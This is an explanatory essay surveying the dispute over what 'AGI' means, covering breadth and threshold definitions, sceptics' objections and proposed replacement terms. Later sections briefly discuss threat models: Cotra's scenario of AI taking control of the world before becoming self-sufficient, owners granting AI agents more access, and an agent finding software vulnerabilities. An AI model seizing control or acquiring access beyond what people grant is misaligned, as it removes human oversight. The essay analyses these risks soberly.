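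The poster's principle is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose that "everything the average person can do" means performing at least as well as the median person on each of 20 tasks. If skills at different tasks were unrelated, only about one person in a million would pass. Skills tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still score below the median on at least one task and so fail this test for strong AGI.

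Another commenter suggests comparing AI with the median person after a month's training in each task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, for example, but we would expect an AGI to play a reasonable game. Training would remove the gaps that come from lack of practice, but half of the people would still be below the median on any given task. A pure breadth definition avoids this problem because it sets no threshold for people or machines to pass. But both sides of the exchange want a threshold, and they disagree about whether it should be low or high.

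The same commenter explains how the dispute arose. People had assumed that a system with GPT's range could also do the other things people do on a computer, but it couldn't. While everyone expected range and dependable human-level ability to arrive together, "AGI" could refer to both. Systems with jagged abilities had the first without the second, so people had to choose which one the term had meant.

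### "Goal-post shifting"

Sceptics complain that a breadth definition lets AI qualify as AGI too easily. About a week after Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced that AGI already existed, Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the announcement "an epic act of goal-post shifting" in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). They also asked Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI and is more optimistic about AI than they are, whether he accepted Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument. They took his diplomatic answer as confirmation that the two had lowered the standard for AGI.

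Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed that the best models could perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in ordinary language with measurable results. Marcus and Davis first objected that this was false, because the models couldn't multiply five-digit numbers as well as a nine-year-old, follow the rules of chess reliably, cross-examine a hostile witness, or write a biography without making things up. The arithmetic example was out of date two years later, when GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the ten-domain test. The complaint about making things up has held up better, because the same model scored zero for avoiding false statements.

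Marcus and Davis also argued that an unexpectedly wide range of uses doesn't make a technology generally intelligent. Engineers developed graphics processors for video games, and people later used them to train AI and mine cryptocurrency. Physicists wanted the World Wide Web for sharing scientific papers, and it became a place to shop. Nobody calls either AGI. Their warning against treating versatility as intelligence is fair, but a graphics processor does a new job only after someone writes a program for it, whereas a language model can attempt many new jobs from a description in plain English.

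Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had chosen a more favourable comparison, with the 1945 computer ENIAC. It was very slow by modern standards, but people still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison shows that a weak machine can deserve the word "general", but not that language models do, because ENIAC was general in a much more definite sense. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that someone can spell out step by step, and language models come with no such guarantee.

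Marcus and Davis also rejected the claim that the most important parts of AGI had already been achieved. "Until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route," they wrote, and they thought several fundamental advances were probably still missing. This is a strong objection to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who claimed to know which parts mattered most, but it doesn't affect the pure breadth definition, which sets no endpoint.

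### The same answer for different reasons

In February 2026, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro took the argument further. In a summary reproduced in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro accuses those who say AGI has arrived of three mistakes. He says they replace the original standard of robustness, generalisation and reliability with success on benchmarks. They also confuse success on benchmarks with the ability to handle new situations, and they overlook that a machine and a person can reach the same answer in completely different ways.

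The accusation about the original standard is only partly right. Marcus and his co-authors cite Legg and Hutter, whose formula does give unreliable agents lower scores, because an agent that often fails earns less reward on average. But the formula sets no minimum score that a system must reach. The early writers who had a standard in mind, such as Goertzel, wanted human-level ability, which better supports the sceptics' case.

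Their best evidence concerns the third mistake. Loru, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had people and language models rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence about a controversial source was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident rating, even if the material they received included an explicit statement that the matter was uncertain. A test that recorded only the ratings would have missed this difference, which matters when someone relies on a model without checking it.

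Someone who holds the breadth definition can say that recognising uncertainty is one more task, and that a model which does it badly is slightly less general. Sceptics are suspicious of this answer because it works for almost any failure. If every failure only lowers the degree to which a system is AGI, no discovery about language models could show that they are not AGI at all, which leaves the claim that AGI is here with little content.

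### Multi-purpose but narrow

In *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), the neurologist Steven Novella responded to Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee who said that AI was not yet "better than any human at any task" but was already "better than most humans at most tasks", which he counted as AGI. Novella thinks that language models are not general because they lack real understanding, depend on work that people produced, and break down when users push them beyond their limits. To him they look like "multi-purpose ANI" (artificial narrow intelligence).

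"Multi-purpose narrow AI" is an awkward label if "narrow" describes the range of things a system can do, because an open-ended range is not narrow. Novella evidently uses the word to mean a lack of understanding, which is a separate property. A system could produce useful work in a hundred fields without any understanding, or understand one subject deeply and nothing else.

But Novella also offers a way to end the argument about the word. Experts could "downgrade" AGI to mean what language models already are, and invent a new term for human-level thinking and understanding. He compares this with medicine, where specialists revise the definition of a disease, or split it into several, as they learn more. Someone who holds the breadth definition could accept this proposal without changing their view, and Novella could keep his view of what language models lack.

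### Creativity and efficiency

Goertzel and Joscha Bach both belonged to the group that first promoted the term AGI, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood it. Goertzel told Musser that Astra helps him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Requiring AGI to do something Goertzel couldn't is a very demanding standard, since a machine that could do everything he can, only faster, would meet nearly every threshold definition. His remark about creativity is more important because it concerns work that Astra may be unable to do at any speed.

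Bach wants a machine far smaller than a human brain that learns and reasons better than a person and needs much less reading. He also objects to how much computing power models use for even simple questions. People would fail his test by definition, since it requires a machine to surpass them. But his point about learning is serious, because a system that needs enormous amounts of text will probably struggle wherever little text exists, such as in a new branch of science or the private habits of one company. The computing power used per question affects whether a system is worth using, but not how many things it can do.

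### Each side accuses the other

Marcus complained that Huang's September announcement came without evidence or definitions, and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make it. Forrester quotes Marcus describing the announcement as "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Forrester, in turn, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Marcus helped develop the ten-domain definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but then cited the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which are far beyond most adults. The chronology doesn't support the charge, because Marcus and Brundage made their bet in December 2024, almost a year before the ten-domain definition came out and long before Astra. But Forrester is right that the two standards are very different. A system could fall short of what the bet requires and still equal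 a well-educated adult, so the bet is weak evidence that Astra isn't AGI by the ten-domain definition.

### What each camp loses

People who expect AI to be transformative used to say "AGI is coming" to warn others to prepare. Under a breadth definition, AGI has already arrived, so the phrase no longer works as a warning. Sceptics can no longer use "That isn't AGI" as shorthand for saying that a system is unreliable, that it doesn't understand what it writes, that it can't take over someone's job, or that a company is exaggerating. They can still make each of these objections, but they have to say which one they mean and defend it separately.

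For Marcus, this would be a small loss, because he usually makes the specific claims anyway. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would lose more. They doubt that the idea of AGI is coherent, and the description of their podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) calls the claim that AGI is here "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". A modest definition makes the claim more coherent, but it also lets companies claim the prestige the word acquired when it meant something grander. Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro see a practical danger that institutions will, as a result, give AI systems more trust and authority than they deserve.

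These complaints show that people had been using one term for a range of abilities, a human standard of performance, a kind of mind and an upheaval in society. A definition that keeps only the range of abilities will disappoint anyone who cared mainly about the others, but this doesn't show that it is wrong about AI. Some of the complaints would also apply to threshold definitions, because if the same answers can come from different mental processes, even a machine that equalled people at every task might not think as they do.

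The breadth definition causes trouble mostly when it is combined with the name AGI, which is one reason some researchers want to drop the name. If a weather service called any rain a "storm", its forecasts could all be correct by its own definition, but people who had learned to stay indoors during storms would either stay in too often or stop listening. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by calling broad models "general-purpose", a term that doesn't suggest a model should have changed the world or that it has a mind.

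### What they would still disagree about

A simple way to find the factual disagreements is to stop using the term "AGI" and see which disputes remain. Huang, Todd and Marcus could all agree that Astra can attempt a very wide range of tasks on a computer, but they would probably disagree about how well it will handle unfamiliar work whose results are hard to check.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that the model looked impressive but that its success on the ARC puzzles did not prove it was AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust its abilities are, and suspects that it will do best where answers are easy to verify and run into many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Basil Halperin described to Roytburg an example of the kind of weakness Marcus has in mind. Halperin asked an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded,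 but he had to supervise it for three hours. One anecdote proves little, but systematic tests of ordinary work could show how common such cases are.

The two camps also disagree about what further progress requires. Marcus and Davis thought in 2023 that AI needed new ideas, including detailed models of the world that a system maintains over time. When Astra played the ARC games, it wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of how each game worked, and Marcus thinks this vindicates what he had argued for nearly a decade. An enthusiast could instead conclude that a language model had acquired the missing ability sooner than sceptics expected. To decide between these views, researchers would need to know how OpenAI built Astra and how far the ability extends beyond games, and neither question depends on how AGI is defined.

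The dispute over whether language models understand anything may be the hardest to settle. Part of it can be tested, as the comparison of news ratings shows, because a system that understands its evidence should become less confident when the evidence is poor. But two people could agree on the results of every such test and still disagree about whether the machine has a mind, and the breadth definition does not resolve that disagreement.

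The disagreement about economic growth is the easiest to put into numbers. Marcus and his co-authors cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A survey that Halperin helped to run found that most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have talked of growth of 5% or 10% a year or more. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, these views have very different implications:

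| Expectation | Effect after ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's upper estimate | Productivity 0.66% higher |
| Half a percentage point of extra growth a year | Economy 5% larger than it would otherwise be |
| Growth of 5% a year | Economy 34% larger |
| Growth of 10% a year | Economy more than twice as large |

Whether someone thinks AGI is here doesn't reliably predict which row they would choose. Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" by the standard of a well-educated adult, yet he expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard". Huang says AGI has arrived, but that 100,000 of his AGI agents would have no chance of building another Nvidia.

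## Why do some researchers want to stop using the term?

Researchers who want to stop using the term AGI give four main reasons. Some say that listeners can no longer tell what a speaker means by it. Others say that it doesn't refer to any event worth preparing for, that it distorts research and politics, or that no intelligence, including ours, is general. A person can accept one of these reasons and reject the rest, and the critics disagree about how much AI will change the world.

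### A direction that became a cloud

Toner thinks AGI used to be a helpful term. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than a single point, but many useful words are fuzzy, including love and justice. In the early 2000s, when typical AI systems filtered spam or detected credit card fraud, every definition of AGI described a distant goal in roughly the same direction, so listeners could understand the term well enough.

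Using one term for several definitions worked as long as people expected abilities to rise together, as they seem to from a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person. A system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities have turned out to be uneven, so it has met some definitions and is still far short of others. People may now use "AGI" for different things without realising it. One person may mean OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with access to tools, another may mean AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third may mean a conscious machine that works like a human brain.

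Toner says the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general in a way that earlier systems were not. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong post that endorses her argument, puts the date at November 2025, when its author thinks AI became able to do real economic work. The dates differ because Toner's depends on breadth and the post's depends on economic work, and both writers complain that the term is ambiguous in this way.

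Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the debate over what AGI means to a drive to the Bay Area. For someone who sets out from the other side of the country, "the Bay Area" is a good enough destination. Near the end of the trip, the driver needs to know whether to go to San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, and passengers who want different cities will disagree about whether they have arrived. The Bay Area is still a real place, and it made sense to drive towards it. By this comparison, people argue more about what AGI means because AI has come close enough for the details to matter, and their confusion doesn't show that the idea was incoherent.

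Irving's comparison and Toner's cloud describe nearly the same situation but suggest different remedies. Irving's suggests keeping the term "AGI" and adding a definition, as a driver can say "the Bay Area" and then give an address. Toner would use only the specific description, because many people will notice only the term. A research paper can add a definition in one sentence, but a headline usually has no room for it.

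*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is less optimistic that details will help. It treats AGI as what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, like "art" or "democracy". Such a word expresses approval, combines several ideas and is open to revision as new cases appear, so rival groups keep disputing its proper use. The paper's example is a 2023 claim by researchers at Microsoft that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, a question that more evidence about the model could not have settled.

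Irving's explanation fits people who want to be understood, since they can end a misunderstanding by saying which definition they mean. Gallie's idea better explains public announcements. As the AGI Society pointed out, neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test in September 2026, and someone who wants the word's prestige has little reason to give one.

### What should anyone do when AGI arrives?

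Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that if a company announced that it had built AGI, by any definition, nobody would have a reason to act differently, including businesses, governments and safety researchers.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded, and because its use had immediate effects, first on the war and then on world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property, because no level of ability has special significance and any effects will take decades to spread.

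Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a different fault in each:

- **Effects on the world.** OpenAI's charter requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. That would certainly matter, but it depends on society as well as on the system. An AI system can't do all of a medical researcher's job if people refuse, rightly, to let it run large experiments on patients. No laboratory test could establish beforehand that a system met such a definition.
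- **Inner workings.** Some researchers want a machine that understands, reasons and learns as people do. These properties are hard to observe, and developers keep building systems that pass behavioural tests, such as Turing's, without having them. AI may also transform society long before it resembles a person in every respect.
- **Behaviour in tests.** This is the most common kind and the easiest to check. It encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests, whether or not they are useful elsewhere.

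To show how little the label "AGI" might mean, some researchers imagine a more competent version of o3 that can find any web page and run any program it needs. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program. It could plausibly meet several definitions of AGI, yet it still couldn't learn a lasting skill from experience without further training, and it would probably fail at many real jobs.

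These researchers expect AGI's economic effects to be slow because electricity, computers and the internet took decades to raise output much. Companies first had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable mainly because it lasted. For the same reason, they doubt that a country would gain much from building AGI a few months before its rivals. They think the speed at which businesses and governments put AI to use matters more.

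Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who warn about AGI confuse capability with power. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the world. Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" combines the two. Proving an unsolved theorem takes capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments also requires people to give the system access to suppliers and laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can withhold that access however capable AI becomes, and that businesses have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision. The distinction is sound, but the danger is reduced only if people do withhold access, and owners have a reason to grant it because an AI agent is more useful to them with more access.

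The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research, because the companies that develop AI also use it. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems have the necessary abilities. AI companies face few of the rules that slow hospitals or banks, and they already automate as much of their own research as they can.

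Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might improve itself at an ever faster rate, and they want early warning systems for it. But they say that no definition of AGI describes that ability, so a system could be AGI without having it, and vice versa. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before supports both sides, because the effect is large and didn't take decades to spread, but it came without any agreement that AGI had arrived.

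Their claim that declaring AGI would have no implications for businesses was too strong when they made it, because Microsoft would have lost valuable rights under its contract with OpenAI at the time. But that consequence came from the contract, not from anything AGI would do, and the two companies have since replaced the clause with dates.

### Dangerous before it is general

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also rejects the idea of an AGI moment, though he is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports his remarks at the India AI Impact Summit that February. He said the idea of AGI reaching human levels might have been exciting a few years ago but is now "meaningless", because AI will be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways" and yet dangerous if the wrong people use it. The International AI Safety Report, which he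 was launching, describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An attacker could use such a system even if it were very bad at other tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that waiting for AGI will lead people to expect a sudden shock, while Bengio fears that it will lead them to overlook dangerous abilities that AI may already have. Bengio's remarks are compatible with the ten-domain definition of AGI that he had helped Hendrycks and colleagues write a few months earlier. That definition scores each ability separately, so people can see that a system is strong in one domain and useless in another, and can act on either finding without waiting for a total score of 100%.

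In correspondence published by Milan, Andrew Conner makes a similar point by imagining people in the nineteenth century predicting an "artificial general machine". Machines became far better than people at digging holes and bending metal. Dishwashers do about as good a job as people but save time, and machines still can't make most clothes without human help. It would be pointless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks, even though machines clearly transformed work.

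Conner still thinks some thresholds are useful. He thinks it would be informative to say that AI is better than nearly all people at nearly all tasks, and that we should plan for this even though we might not notice the day it became true. Todd's position is close to this. It is a fair reply to everyone who rejects milestones, since a city can plan for a population of a million without knowing exactly when it will reach that number.

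### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are concerned with what the term does to research. They want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal", the single aim that guides the whole field. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | News reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
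| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Describing a model that links objects to their visual context as having "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a political or ethical choice as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck determine the goal | Competing for the top score on a popular benchmark |
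| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a flexible tool to put off decisions about its purpose | A system advertised as able to act in any environment |
| Normalised exclusion | The people affected, and experts in other fields, have no say | Claims that AI can replace experts, made without consulting them |

One of the traps is to hide disagreement about a concept by talking as if everyone wanted the same thing. The disagreement itself is not a trap. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that people also dispute what privacy and fairness mean, and that the dispute about privacy helps the concept adapt to new technology.

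"Generality debt" is the trap most relevant to breadth. It is named after "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. A developer who says that a model is for everything can put off deciding which tasks it must do well, who will use it and what counts as a failure. Someone will have to decide eventually, and by then it may be harder. For example, a hospital that adopts such a model has to work out for itself which tasks are safe to hand over.

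Leaving "generality" undefined causes several problems. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, such as a lift carrying its maximum stated load, but a product meant for every environment has no standard conditions. Benchmarks that claim to measure general ability tend to be collections of specific tasks, which may not match what users need. Researchers also use "general" for properties as different as handling several types of data and coping with examples that were not in the training data, so a paper that reports progress on one can seem to show progress on another. Finally, a researcher who assumes that generality is good never has to ask which kinds are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to define specific, measurable properties and then argue for the value of those properties.

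Postponing decisions about what a system is for can still be worthwhile. Nobody designed language models separately for translation, tax questions and programming, and developers who had insisted on choosing the uses in advance would have missed many of them. It is probably sensible for developers of general tools to keep a record of what they have postponed and deal with it before people depend on the result, as good programmers do when they take shortcuts.

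The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals at once and giving a larger role to other disciplines and to the people whom AI affects. It also considers the reply that AGI could remain the goal if researchers defined it better. Google DeepMind's levels, for example, separate questions that earlier definitions had mixed together. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but they think people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word now has such cultural significance that careful definitions won't stop the hype.

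These researchers make a better case against vague goals in general than against AGI in particular. One of their examples is that most researchers spent decades neglecting the type of AI that now dominates the field. That neglect had little to do with AGI, and early users of the term were protesting against what they saw as the field's overly narrow aims. Competition for benchmark scores is also common in research that never mentions AGI. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal leaves at least as much room for disagreement as AGI does, although researchers have established ways to find out whether a product helps the people who use it.

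### Who gains from the word?

Hanna and Bender argue that the term's vagueness is useful to people who sell AI. They say definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build it, and that the promise of limitless abundance helps executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private and public money. They call claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract", because the prospect of a machine that will solve everything gives governments an excuse to neglect present problems. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

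The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* develops the same charge. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so abstract and absolute takes priority over any other use of the money. In the past, people who promised technical solutions to social problems had to explain how the technology would work, whereas people who promise AGI leave that to the future machine. The institute compares promises about AGI with the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money in the 1980s on broad advances in AI and failed by its own standards. The institute also thinks people who warn of human extinction help the industry, because they too describe AI as all-powerful.

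A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, but this confuses the training task with the range of tasks the trained model can do. People who hold the breadth definition have the better argument on this point.

Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, is also suspicious of companies, but he wants to keep the term and hold them to its earlier meaning. He says that OpenAI's description of AGI in February 2023, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", roughly matched what he and others meant, and that there has since been "mission creep" towards easier definitions based on economic value. This chronology doesn't fit well with the fact that one of these easier definitions comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. Still, keeping the term has an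 advantage, because critics who give it up can no longer use it to remind companies of what they promised.

Dropping the term "AGI" might also achieve little, because companies can attach its prestige to another term. In several of Hanna and Bender's examples, people promise miracles from "AI" rather than "AGI". According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman has said that we are already starting to slip past human-level AGI towards "superintelligence". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* says in its full title that the rebranding "doesn’t make it accurate".

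### "No such thing as general intelligence"

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, think the word "general" is a mistake. They argue that people are specialised, and they set three requirements for any definition meant to guide the field. The goal has to be feasible, the definition has to be consistent with its own claim to generality, and researchers must be able to measure progress towards the goal.

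They judge that every leading definition fails at least one:

- **Not feasible:** Legg and Hutter's measure, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment.
- **Not consistent:** the ten-domain definition and Hassabis's "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", because each covers only human abilities and is therefore not general.
- **Not assessable:** OpenAI's charter, because a test would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks. They also call it inconsistent, since it covers only valuable work.

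The objection that the term is inconsistent holds only if "general" means "unlimited", and few people read it that way. The objection to Legg and Hutter is also weak, because their formula is a scale on which one system can score higher than another, even though no system could reach the top.

Their case for specialised systems is more substantial. With a fixed budget, a developer who adds more unrelated tasks can put less effort into each. Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another. They cite AlphaFold, which achieved its results by concentrating on the shapes of proteins, and conclude that we should not use the same AI to predict those shapes and to fold laundry.

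Tasks often have a lot in common, though, and then one general system can need less training than many specialists. Suppose that each of 100 tasks takes 90 units of training that would be useful for all of them and 10 units of its own. Building 100 separate systems would take 10,000 units, while one system that learned the shared part once would need 1,090. A system trained for all 1,090 units on a single task would probably still beat the general system at it. The decision to build specialists therefore depends on whether a developer wants the best possible result at one task or good results at many.

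In place of AGI, the paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. SAI is measured by how fast a system learns. LeCun had already proposed another substitute. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records him explaining that his group at Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence" (AMI, pronounced like *ami*, the French for "friend") because human intelligence is too specialised for AGI to be the right name.

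SAI corrects one real fault by rewarding a system for learning new skills instead of for having been trained on them. But it is still a threshold definition, and a very demanding one, because the system must be able to surpass people at *any* task they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined and say that the exact definition hardly affects their argument, but it does affect their requirement that progress be measurable. A tester can measure how fast a system learns one task, but to give the system an overall score, the tester has to choose the tasks and their weights, as with any measure of breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that SAI points towards the kinds of system LeCun has long favoured, which learn a model of the world instead of predicting the next word. That may be a good research programme, but its merits don't depend on what the goal is called.

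### Does "general" mean "universal"?

Hassabis drew his distinction between general and universal intelligence in reply to a December 2025 podcast on which LeCun had repeated his argument. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides. Hassabis concedes that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. He says brains and large AI models are still general because they are approximately Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

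Calling a system general because it could learn anything in principle sets the bar too low to be of much use. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could carry out any computation, and a program that tried every possible rule in turn would eventually find the right one for any computable pattern. By this standard, that program would be as general as a person, even though it might take longer than the age of the universe to find the rule.

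Hassabis has a better argument about chess. LeCun says that people "suck" at it because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis answers that it's impressive people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are evidence that human abilities reach far beyond the tasks that shaped them, which is close to what most people mean by "general". Being general in this sense doesn't require being good at every possible task.

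"General" has another meaning in psychology. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that research on human mental tests has a definition of general intelligence, which people arguing about AI have largely ignored. That research concerns the g factor, which is inferred from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. People show this tendency even if LeCun is right that they are useless at most possible problems.

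Hassabis's and LeCun's views of AI are closer than the exchange suggests. In January 2026, according to Fortune, Hassabis said there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from systems built exactly like today's, and that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed. LeCun also says that language models alone won't be enough. They could agree on what is missing and still disagree about whether to call the resulting system general.

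### Comparing the replacements

Most people who reject the term have something to put in its place:

| Replacement | What it refers to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research | The ability that would bring about the change in question | Each needs its own definition, and none covers everything |
| Self-sufficient AI population | AI and machinery that could keep copying themselves if everyone died | Some dangers could arrive much earlier |
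| Superintelligence | AI far beyond people in most or all ways | Companies and governments already use it loosely |
| Powerful AI | Great ability combined with freedom to act | Mixes what a system can do with what people let it do |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | AI that can learn to surpass people at any human task | Leaves open which tasks outside the human range matter |
| General-purpose AI | Systems with many uses | Implies nothing about level of ability |

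Toner thinks the right replacement for "AGI" depends on why someone wanted to use the term. A person who expects a sudden change should name the ability that would cause it. For example, fully automated AI research might lead to runaway progress, while AI as adaptable as people might lead to permanent job losses. Someone who only means that AI has a long way to go can say that, or say "superintelligence", which she thought was still distant enough to indicate a direction. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* had already described "superintelligence" as too vague. The word became vaguer in September 2026, when the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI.

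Cotra avoids the term "AGI", which she says "practically begs to be watered down". She instead asks on Planned Obsolescence when AI systems could keep themselves going if every human suddenly died. They would have to keep the power running, repair their own hardware, mine materials, make chips and build more data centres. In January 2026 she thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Many people who say that AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd, a disagreement that is easy to miss when people talk only about "AGI".

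Self-sufficiency is less useful as a warning sign. Cotra says that AI might take control of the world while still depending on people for physical work, so nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. She also expects a period when people still do a few jobs in the supply chain and nobody knows whether AI could replace them. People could therefore disagree about whether AI had reached the milestone, but they would at least be disagreeing about concrete things such as power stations and chip factories.

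*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes keeping the term AGI and adding a new stage between narrow and general intelligence. It argues that however AGI is defined, pursuing it directly is premature until researchers have developed the intermediate abilities it would depend on. The new stage might give researchers a more manageable goal, but it also adds another boundary to dispute.

### Which objections apply to the breadth definition?

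The complaint that AGI is not a milestone mostly doesn't apply to the pure breadth definition, which doesn't treat AGI as one. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that models are highly general and still say that nobody needs to act on that. LeCun's argument doesn't undermine the definition either, since a system can be more or less general without being able to do everything. Bengio gives up on the idea of an AGI moment because AI abilities are jagged, or uneven across tasks, but a breadth measure can show this if it reports the separate scores as well as the total.

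Generality debt is a bigger problem for this definition, because someone who reports only that a system can do many tasks hasn't said which tasks matter or why. Publishing the list of tasks and their weights would solve much of this problem, but readers would then learn more from the list than from the label. The definition also relies on behaviour in tests, so developers can raise a system's score by training it on the tasks they expect it to be tested on. Because the definition sets such a low bar, it is also the easiest one for a company to use in an advertisement.

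Toner's complaint that "AGI" has too many meanings to communicate clearly applies fully to the breadth definition, which adds another meaning far from what most listeners expect. Her remark that ChatGPT was already "general" in 2022 supports the definition's description of language models as general, but she takes it as a reason to stop using the word. A writer who means only breadth can avoid the misunderstanding by saying "general-purpose AI".

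A commenter on the LessWrong post raises a difficulty for any definition based on what a system can do by asking when humans first became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s, but people in the Stone Age may have had the necessary brains and lacked only the surroundings. Even today, nobody could produce a working design alone in a room with a notepad. The same question applies to AI models, because they do much better with the right tools and memory, as Astra did on the ARC games. Anyone who counts the tasks a model can do has to decide whether to test it alone, with its current equipment, or with the best equipment anyone might build for it.
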